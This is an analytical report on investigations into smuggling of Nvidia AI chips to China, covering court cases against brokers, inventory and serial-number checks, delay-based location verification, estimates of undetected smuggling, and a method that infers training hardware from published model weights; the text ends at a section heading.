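Greg Lui, 38, owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on three counts: conspiracy to break the export rules, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*, and a judge released him on bail of about $1.5 million. His lawyer argued that Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking at an associate in New York and had not tried to flee. No court had convicted him as of the last report.

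Prosecutors say Lui emailed a co-conspirator in January 2024 that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers with restricted chips. The email included a compliance form in which the company acknowledged that it could not pass the servers on to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Later that month, prosecutors say, Lui ordered 27 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. They contained Nvidia H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. In March a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China.

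The price works out to about $282,000 per server, which is consistent with a machine containing eight H100s, so the shipment was probably 216 chips. At that price, the whole alleged scheme would amount to about 8,500 H100s, though it also included older A100s. That is a little over 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of what had reached China by the end of 2025.

| Record | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
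|---|---|---|
| Compliance form for 70 servers | Knowledge of the rule | The form promises that the servers will stay out of China, which also helps the defence |
| Purchase order for 27 servers | Lui's part in the deal; what the goods were | Where the buyer meant them to go |
| Packing list to Kuala Lumpur | Movement of controlled goods | Malaysia needed no licence at the time |
| Email to a Malaysian official | Forbidden destination; the writer's knowledge | What Lui knew in January |
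| $176 million from two Malaysian firms | Lui's part, on a larger scale | Which servers the money paid for, and whose money it was |
| Commerce Department licence files | Absence of a licence | Little, if the destination is proved |
| Statement by an FBI official | Sale to the Chinese government | The evidence behind it |

The first leg of the journey was lawful if Lui believed the servers would stay in Malaysia, but illegal if he knew they were going on to China, because US rules treat goods that pass through a country as exports to their final destination. The case therefore depends on what he knew in January 2024, and the email that best proves the destination dates from two months later. Prosecutors say he and others gave manufacturers false papers about the end users, which would settle whether he knew the destination if they can show he knew the papers were false.

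Prosecutors say the packing list identified the servers as containing chips that needed a licence for China, according to MyNewsLA.com's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). If Lui handled the list, a printed warning would make it hard for him to deny knowing about the licence requirement. A model number alone would be much weaker evidence that he knew, although a server dealer could be expected to know what an H100 was.

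The defence may also challenge the email's admissibility. American courts admit a co-conspirator's statement against a defendant only if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to advance it, and telling an official that the goods went to China does not seem to advance a smuggling scheme. The writer may have been answering an inquiry. But Earthmade kept receiving money from the two Malaysian firms until October 2024. If Lui learned in March what had happened to the 27 servers and kept selling to the same people, he would struggle to claim that they had deceived him about the later sales.

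The $176 million is by far the largest figure tied to a specific record, and it covers less than 60% of the alleged total. News reports describe the payers either as shipping companies or as companies involved in the shipments. The difference matters because a shipping company normally charges to move goods and does not pay for them, while a payment from a reseller would be routine.

The claim about the Chinese government has the least public support. In the Justice Department's release, Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, said that Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. The account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer in China. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless reported that, according to the indictment, the sale was to the Chinese government, and Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to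 20 years in prison* listed the government among the buyers. STL.News, a much smaller outlet, warned readers about the difference between the official's statement and the account of the servers.

STL.News also quotes John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, on dummy servers that the conspirators supposedly staged for inspectors. His statement in the Justice Department's release is different and doesn't mention them, possibly because the department edited the release about an hour and a half after posting it. The indictment is therefore a better source for the dummy servers than the quotation.

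Officials have not named the manufacturer either. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that Earthmade's website offered many Supermicro-based servers and one from Dell. Those listings justified his asking Supermicro, but they don't show who built these 27 machines.

### Seventy-four servers out of 130

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. For attribution, 74 is the more useful figure, and reporting that all 130 were smuggled into China would overstate the prosecutors' case by about three quarters. The figure implies that they have separate evidence of arrival for some servers but not for the other 56, which may be in Taiwan, in a third country,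 or in China without a record that anyone has found.

The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so any of the 74 that did arrive almost certainly had no American licence. The Taiwanese court will apply Taiwanese law, so a conviction would be good evidence that the defendants moved the servers, but it would not be a ruling on American licensing. On 1 December EconoTimes reported the indictment but no verdict.

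### Working backwards from a chip

Investigators sometimes begin with the product. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI accelerator. It found a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020, when US rules cut off Huawei's supply.

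The tracing takes four steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each.

1. Find the factory. Analysts strip the packaging and photograph the die under a microscope. The size and shape of the transistors differ between manufacturers, so an experienced laboratory can usually recognise TSMC's work.
2. Find the date. TSMC made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei quite legally, so the die might have been old stock. A layout that TSMC first produced after September 2020 rules that out.
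3. Find the customer. A factory prints each design with its own set of masks, which work like stencils, and keeps the files. TSMC could therefore compare the photographed layout with its customers' orders. Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain.
4. Find how the die got from the customer to Huawei. Reuters could not determine this.

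Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said it had complied with the law and had given TSMC a detailed report to show it was not involved. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government about the die.

According to Reuters, the US government ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. It also told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless a trusted designer or packaging firm vouches for it. This shifted the burden from knowing the customer to proving facts about the chip, which was sensible because the order in this case had apparently looked legitimate. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had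 made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design and that most had probably gone to Huawei.

The microscope evidence and TSMC's files make it very likely that a die made for Sophgo ended up in a Huawei product. They don't prove that Sophgo sent it there, since a middleman could have bought the dies, or Huawei could have used Sophgo's name without everyone at Sophgo knowing. Heim's number makes those explanations harder to believe, because a designer that pays for millions of dies should be able to say who received them. But the public record contains no invoice or message between the two companies, and the Entity List entry doesn't supply that evidence.

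### Why brokers get named and users do not

None of the defendants in these cases is accused of training an AI model on the chips. They ran resellers and logistics or technology companies, or arranged deals, and most were in places where they could be arrested, including Lui in San Gabriel, Gong in New York and Yuan in Virginia. A Chinese cloud company that bought the same servers has its staff and records in China, and the Chinese government won't hand over either.

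American law gives prosecutors little reason to identify the end user, since they can convict a broker without showing who ultimately received the goods. Proving who that was would take foreign witnesses and perhaps intelligence that the government prefers to keep out of court. Justice Department policy also discourages prosecutors from publicly naming people and companies they have not charged, so "a China-based buyer" may be someone investigators have already identified. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, the authorities have not identified Lui's alleged co-conspirators.

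The brokers may not know who the final user is. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur often sells to another dealer, who sells to a company in Shenzhen that resells to whoever pays most, and each needs to know only its own buyer. When a broker does know more, a plea agreement is the best way to identify the user. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty in November 2026 and must give prosecutors information and testimony on request.

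## Checking whether the chips are where the buyer says

A waybill can show that a server arrived in Kuala Lumpur, but not that it was still there a year later. Checking that requires visiting the building, comparing what the buyer imported with what it has installed, or measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Visits and stock counts produced much of the public evidence in the two largest known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed.

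### Visits and serial numbers

BIS officers visit foreign buyers to carry out end-use checks. Before a sale, they check whether the buyer exists and has a use for the goods, and afterwards, in a post-shipment verification, they check whether the goods arrived and stayed there. American officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent. BIS worked with Singaporean law enforcement when it checked Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, in June 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

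Sellers also visit customers, though not always to look for smuggling. Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order among the alleged diversions, so the visit apparently didn't stop the diversion.

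An inspector cannot tell whose machines they are by counting them, so the manufacturer gives each server a serial number, prints it on a label and records it in the sales file. The inspector can then check the machines against the list of serial numbers sold to that customer. The inspector can also use the number to trace a server found elsewhere to its first sale.

In November 2026, Bloomberg tried to trace a rack in Shanghai by its serial number, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts. A Chinese firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had borrowed 96 million yuan against equipment that included a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 Blackwell chips, and the lender's filing gave the serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server builder, and a model that matched the GB300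 rack. The trace ended when Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when.

The database confirms only that Gigabyte made such a rack. The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is the filing. A borrower can exaggerate its collateral, although a bank has good reason to inspect what it is lending against. If the rack is there, someone broke American rules in getting it there, as with any Blackwell chip in China.

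The discovery of Nvidia-powered servers at the Shanghai site is much weaker evidence of who put them there. Bloomberg reported no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. But Shuoyao says it is a Megaspeed service provider, with a relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and in 2024 Megaspeed used a rendering of the same Shanghai project to describe its largest data centre to investors. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not answered repeated questions about the project.

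Another firm at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, declared 32 H200 servers without serial numbers, so they can't be looked up. In May 2025 it had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". If that shipment was the 32 servers, each cost about $344,000, a believable price for a server with eight H200s. But plenty of other equipment could add up to $11 million.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

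A serial number on a sticker identifies a machine only as long as nobody moves the sticker, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case say somebody did. The three defendants are Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer" in the indictment.

The alleged scheme used a pass-through company, a front that takes delivery and sends the goods on. Liaw and Chang allegedly found buyers in China and then directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment does not name, to place the orders (Fortune, 2026). The servers passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, and workers repackaged them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Anyone at Supermicro who checked only the purchase order would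 have seen a Southeast Asian customer.

That customer then had to account for servers it no longer had. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment says the conspirators set up nonworking replicas in the customer's warehouses to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. They allegedly did it again before a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that there were thousands of replicas. Sun and another broker allegedly loosened the real servers' stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas, and the Justice Department says security cameras filmed them.

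If the account is right, an inspector comparing labels with the sales list could have found that every number matched. But the thousands of dummies also suggest that thousands of real servers had gone, since nobody needs a replica of a server that is still in the warehouse.

Some checks do not depend on labels. Recent Nvidia data centre chips have a secret key built in at the factory, and an inspector who switches on a server can request a reply signed with that key. A nonworking replica fails this test immediately. An inspector can also check whether the buyer could have run what it bought. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company did not have the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the company's purchases contained about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers of eight chips each, which would draw more than 100 megawatts at full load. A buyer without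 a contract for that much electricity could not have been running them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which the Indian Express lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was set for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The German stock-news site AktienCheck reported in *Super Micro Aktie* that the trial began that day, but gave no verdict. Mint's explainer, written after 13 November, mentions no trial and says nobody has proved the allegations in court.

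Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and the indictment calls it only "the U.S. Manufacturer". The company says the alleged conduct broke its policies, as The Stack reports, and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to a separate investigation there, but Supermicro says it has been responsive. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them. Sun's four counts concern the export and the cover-up, so his plea does not by itself establish who the customers were.

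The staged inspection is also stronger evidence against Sun than against Liaw. The public evidence of what Liaw knew is largely messages, which Fortune (2026) quotes. Liaw told an executive that 512 B200s could ship by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" A seller with an honest customer in Southeast Asia might also have hurried, because exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-May 2025.

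In March the executive replied to Liaw with a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and Liaw answered with a row of sobbing emojis, which could mean guilt, alarm or sympathy. The March warning is worse for Liaw, and it would matter under the civil standard of "conscious disregard" even if a jury thought it did not prove a crime.

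#### $2.5 billion or $510 million

The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA. Many reports give that figure as the value of the servers the defendants diverted to China, but the servers that prosecutors specifically say went there were worth at least about $510 million and went between late April and mid-May 2025.

The indictment also says that "most" of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, which implies more than half. Epoch AI therefore puts the diverted amount between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $1.25 billion would be about 70,000 and $510 million about 29,000.

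Prosecutors probably have shipment records for those few weeks in 2025 and infer the rest from the shortage of space and the fakes in the warehouse. The inference is good, but it doesn't show how many servers were diverted. A newspaper that wants a number prosecutors have tied to particular weeks should use $510 million.

### The gap in Megaspeed's stock

Stock reconciliation means comparing what a firm brought in with what it can account for. In late 2025 Bloomberg published such a comparison for Megaspeed. According to Thairath Online, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips. According to a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia had catalogued equipment that Megaspeed owned at its sites equivalent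 to some 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports.

The figure of 50,000 chips comes from subtracting one list from another, and customs officers and Nvidia staff compiled the lists for different purposes. The gap could have several explanations, so none of this shows that 50,000 chips left Southeast Asia.

| Explanation | Breach of US export rules? | What would confirm it |
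|---|---|---|
| Servers were in storage, waiting for power or cooling | No | Warehouse records and a visit |
| Nvidia made its count before the last imports arrived | No | The date of each entry in both lists |
| Customs data counted some servers twice, for instance if they moved between Malaysia and Indonesia | No | Serial numbers on the import papers |
| Nvidia did not see every site | No | Leases and electricity bills for the others |
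| Megaspeed passed servers to another user outside China | Yes, if the user's headquarters were in China and it had no licence | Sale contracts and company registers |
| Somebody sent the servers to China | Yes | Matching serial numbers found in China |

Storage is a reasonable explanation for a few weeks or months, but it becomes expensive. At a rental price of, say, $2 an hour, the owner of 50,000 idle chips loses $2.4 million of income a day. Double counting could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if more than a third of the recorded imports were repeats. It is harder to rule out that Nvidia counted too early, because the buyer was importing billions of dollars' worth of hardware and the count covers only one point in time.

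Power capacity is a separate test, as in the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware notes that Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity was also too small for the chips it had imported. A data centre operator owned by Bain Capital later ended its contract with Megaspeed in Malaysia and gave 68.4 megawatts to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That would power roughly 38,000 Blackwell chips, if each needs about 1.8 kilowatts including its share of the server. Running all 136,000 GPUs would take roughly 200 megawatts. The lost contract also complicates any later count, because equipment at that site would have had to move elsewhere for a lawful reason.

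Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but it spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). A rental company that pays cash for servers would normally record the purchase under investing activities. Megaspeed may have bought the servers on credit, leased them, or recorded them as goods for resale, which accountants list elsewhere. All three can be lawful, and each would leave contracts showing who financed the hardware.

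Megaspeed says that it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange summarising Bloomberg's report. Nvidia was defending its own sales as well as its customer. It had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, after Commerce Department investigators asked for its records, and was still refusing to sell to Megaspeed when Bloomberg's report came out. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership.

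In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the company did not say how many GPUs it has, which models they are, or what BIS had looked at. A useful census would start from the import records, give a location for every serial number, and get signed replies from chips that are running. It would also need to explain where each machine was in November 2025, since a count a year later would show only where the machines are now. The law firm works for Megaspeed, so outsiders will want to see the list itself.

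On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. By then Commerce had been investigating for about two years and had visited the company, but neither Commerce nor the Justice Department had announced charges. Officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China, which Beijing calls groundless. Even if the suspicion is correct, it doesn't show where the 50,000 chips are.

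### Measuring distance by signal delay

A server at a known place can also check a chip's location from far away, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), or about 200 kilometres in optical fibre. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server records the round-trip time. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number rules out an answer prepared in advance. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

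Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would need at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, or anywhere else in mainland China.

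A fast reply can clear a buyer, but a slow one proves much less. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds to reply could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, but a chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply just as slowly over a congested or indirect connection. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to send an inspector.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes using communication delays to check where a chip is. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from these delays, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips and require exporters to report diversions they learn of.

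Optional software mostly produces evidence about customers who have nothing to hide. A compulsory check would cover the others, but the result would still need interpreting:

- A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet.
- Delays can't separate places on either side of a nearby border. A 3-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi puts the chip within 450 kilometres, and the Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 kilometres away.
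- A chip in Kuala Lumpur passes the test even if a company in Shanghai is renting it, which since November 2026 can itself be a reason why the exporter needed a licence.
- A chip that has moved to China reveals nothing about who moved it.

Internet addresses are cruder evidence of where chips are. If a server is open to the internet, its software may report the chip model, and public registers show which network operator holds the address. But the operator's customers can be in another city or country, and whoever runs the server can change what the software reports. If a server at a Chinese operator's address reports Blackwell chips, that is a good lead, but a serial number or photograph is still needed to show that the chips arrived.

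### Estimating what nobody detected

All these checks apply to buyers whom somebody already suspects. To measure total smuggling, researchers have to estimate the undetected part. Three estimates are public. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated the total for 2024, Aqib Zakaria, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025, and Epoch AI covered both years. The figures below come from Epoch AI's comparison and are in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

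| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The medians in a row do not add up exactly because the distributions are lopsided. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but 23% higher in number of chips, 466,000 against 378,000. Slightly more than half of the disagreement is therefore about how many chips were smuggled, and the rest is about which models. Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells in 2025, based on the Supermicro indictment, the Megaspeed gap and a Financial Times report that the B200 was the most widely available model on the black market.

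The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS. If the CNAS assumptions about Chinese dealers are wrong, all three estimates are less reliable.

One of Epoch AI's two calculations multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year. Reporters had counted 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150. Annual sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer, and gets a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

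The other calculation estimates the total by taking the chips in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters detect. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is about 25%. Dividing by it gives 1.1 million, more than twice the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from this method.

Most of the difference comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies first. It counts between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the allegations report is accurate, which leaves about 153,000.

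| Share of smuggling detected | Total from the raw allegations | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is a rough reconstruction, but it is close to Epoch AI's own range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median is lower than 610,000, presumably because its simulation draws from whole ranges, not just their midpoints. Epoch AI then averages this estimate with the one based on dealers, which gives a final median of 660,000.

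The detection rate matters more than anything else in the table, but there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI based its median partly on studies that found about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

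Dividing by one detection rate also assumes that the undetected cases resemble the known ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of the alleged total, and a scheme worth billions of dollars may be easier to notice than a dealer moving a few servers a month. In that case, multiplying the big cases by four exaggerates the total. The estimate also depends heavily on two investigations. If Megaspeed's census found every chip, the 610,000 in the table would fall to about 435,000. If prosecutors could also prove only $510 million against the Supermicro defendants, it would fall to about 190,000, unless the detection rate also changed.

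Trade records do little to narrow the range. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, less than the roughly $282,000 that Lui allegedly paid for each server in the Earthmade case. Even if every shipment was a full server, the 50 would hold about 400 chips, less than a tenth of 1% of Epoch AI's median. If the median is roughly right, nearly all of the trade travelled under descriptions that a search of customs data doesn't catch.

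## Identifying the hardware from a model's published weights

Customs data and serial numbers tend to lead investigators to a broker or a warehouse, and rarely to the company that ran the chips. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published a method that starts with that company instead. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights. DePue found that some of these files contain a hardware trace, a pattern that shows what kind of chip produced the model's starting values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports a Blackwell trace in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

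Researchers already knew that hardware affects a model's weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper, addresses how to check training done by an untrusted party. One obstacle is that two models trained on different types of chip can learn different weights, even from the same data in the same order. The paper treats this difference as a problem to control, while DePue used a hardware-dependent difference that arises before training begins as evidence.

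### How the chip arranges the starting values

Before training, software fills the model's weights with numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one initial number, the seed. Engineers use these generators because the same seed and settings let them repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models on Nvidia chips, uses a generator called Philox.

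A large model needs billions of starting values, so the chip divides the work among many threads that run at the same time. The seed determines the sequence of numbers each thread produces. The first thread fills position 1, the second fills position 2, and so on. After every thread has written once, the first begins another round.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the first fills 1, 41 and 81. With *N* workers, position *p* gets a number from worker ((*p* − 1) mod *N*) + 1, so the two teams fill the same row like this:

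| Position | 48 workers | 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 81 | Worker 33, second number | Worker 1, third number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The two rows agree only in positions 1 to 40, where every worker writes its first number. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), about 6% of the values in DePue's example stay in the same place, which would fit a row of about 640 positions. In a real array of hundreds of millions of weights, well under 1% stay in the same place.

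On a real chip the number of workers depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For a large array, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each core.

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 (SXM version, for servers), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips with the same number of cores leave the same trace in a model's weights, so this method cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300. That ambiguity hardly matters for export control, because the same ban covers both of these Blackwell chips. But a Hopper trace is no evidence of a breach, because it could come from an H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and could sell there until the October 2023 rule.

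### Searching for the seed

Training changes nearly all of the starting values of a model's weights. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each word fragment or symbol it can handle, and some rows belong to symbols that never appeared in the training data. Training can leave those rows unchanged, as iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) explains. The other weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

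A weak relationship is enough because there are so many weights. If two lists of *n* numbers have a correlation of *r*, the match is about *r* × √*n* standard deviations, or sigma, above chance. A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible on a chart, but across 100 million weights it is 100 sigma above chance.

DePue knew neither the seed nor the thread count, so he searched about six trillion combinations. Philox can calculate any number in a sequence without computing the earlier ones, so a search program can test each combination on a sample of positions instead of rebuilding the whole model. He kept the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it on weights he had held out of the search.

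He needed the held-out weights because anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find some that seem to fit by chance. The best of *N* worthless guesses should reach roughly √(2 ln *N*) sigma, which is 7.7 for six trillion. Unemployment Labs puts this at about 8. Its strongest evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test it reports reaches 20. A search a million times larger would raise the chance level only to about 9.3.

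Two further checks support the same conclusion. Changing the seed by one destroyed the match, and so did changing the core and thread counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The seed recovery is also not very surprising, because *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) had shown a year earlier that Philox is open to practical, low-cost attacks.

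The sigma figures measure only how unlikely it is that a match arose by chance. A 1,385-sigma match to a 152-core layout would be just as strong if another chip with 152 active cores had produced the weights.

### Known answers and real chips

Unemployment Labs found 24 models whose developers had publicly said what hardware they used, and the method's result matched the developer's statement every time. This is a good result, but the test was small enough that a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in twenty attempts. A much larger test would be hard to arrange because developers seldom name their hardware, as Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found in an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026.

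A method that always output "Hopper" would do well on the 24 if most of them were Hopper models, so the known Blackwell models are the informative cases. One is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The method inferred 152 cores for it.

DePue's best experiment came from DeepSeek's habits. The company had used the same seed for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026. Any difference in how the numbers were laid out would therefore have to come from something else, such as the chip. DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on an H100 and a B300:

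- The H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in V3, and the B300 could not. DeepSeek had disclosed that it trained V3 on H800s, which have the same layout as the H100.
- The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of them.

DePue chose the 469 rows, presumably because they looked untouched, so the 95% success rate may not be typical of the whole model. But his selection cannot explain why one chip succeeded and the other failed on the same rows.

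For Moonshot's Kimi K3 he rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tested. iXBT reports that the rows matched the original values, while Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes a very high correlation. Soha's description is weaker, but under either one the chance of 13 whole rows agreeing by accident is negligible.

### The six models, and the others

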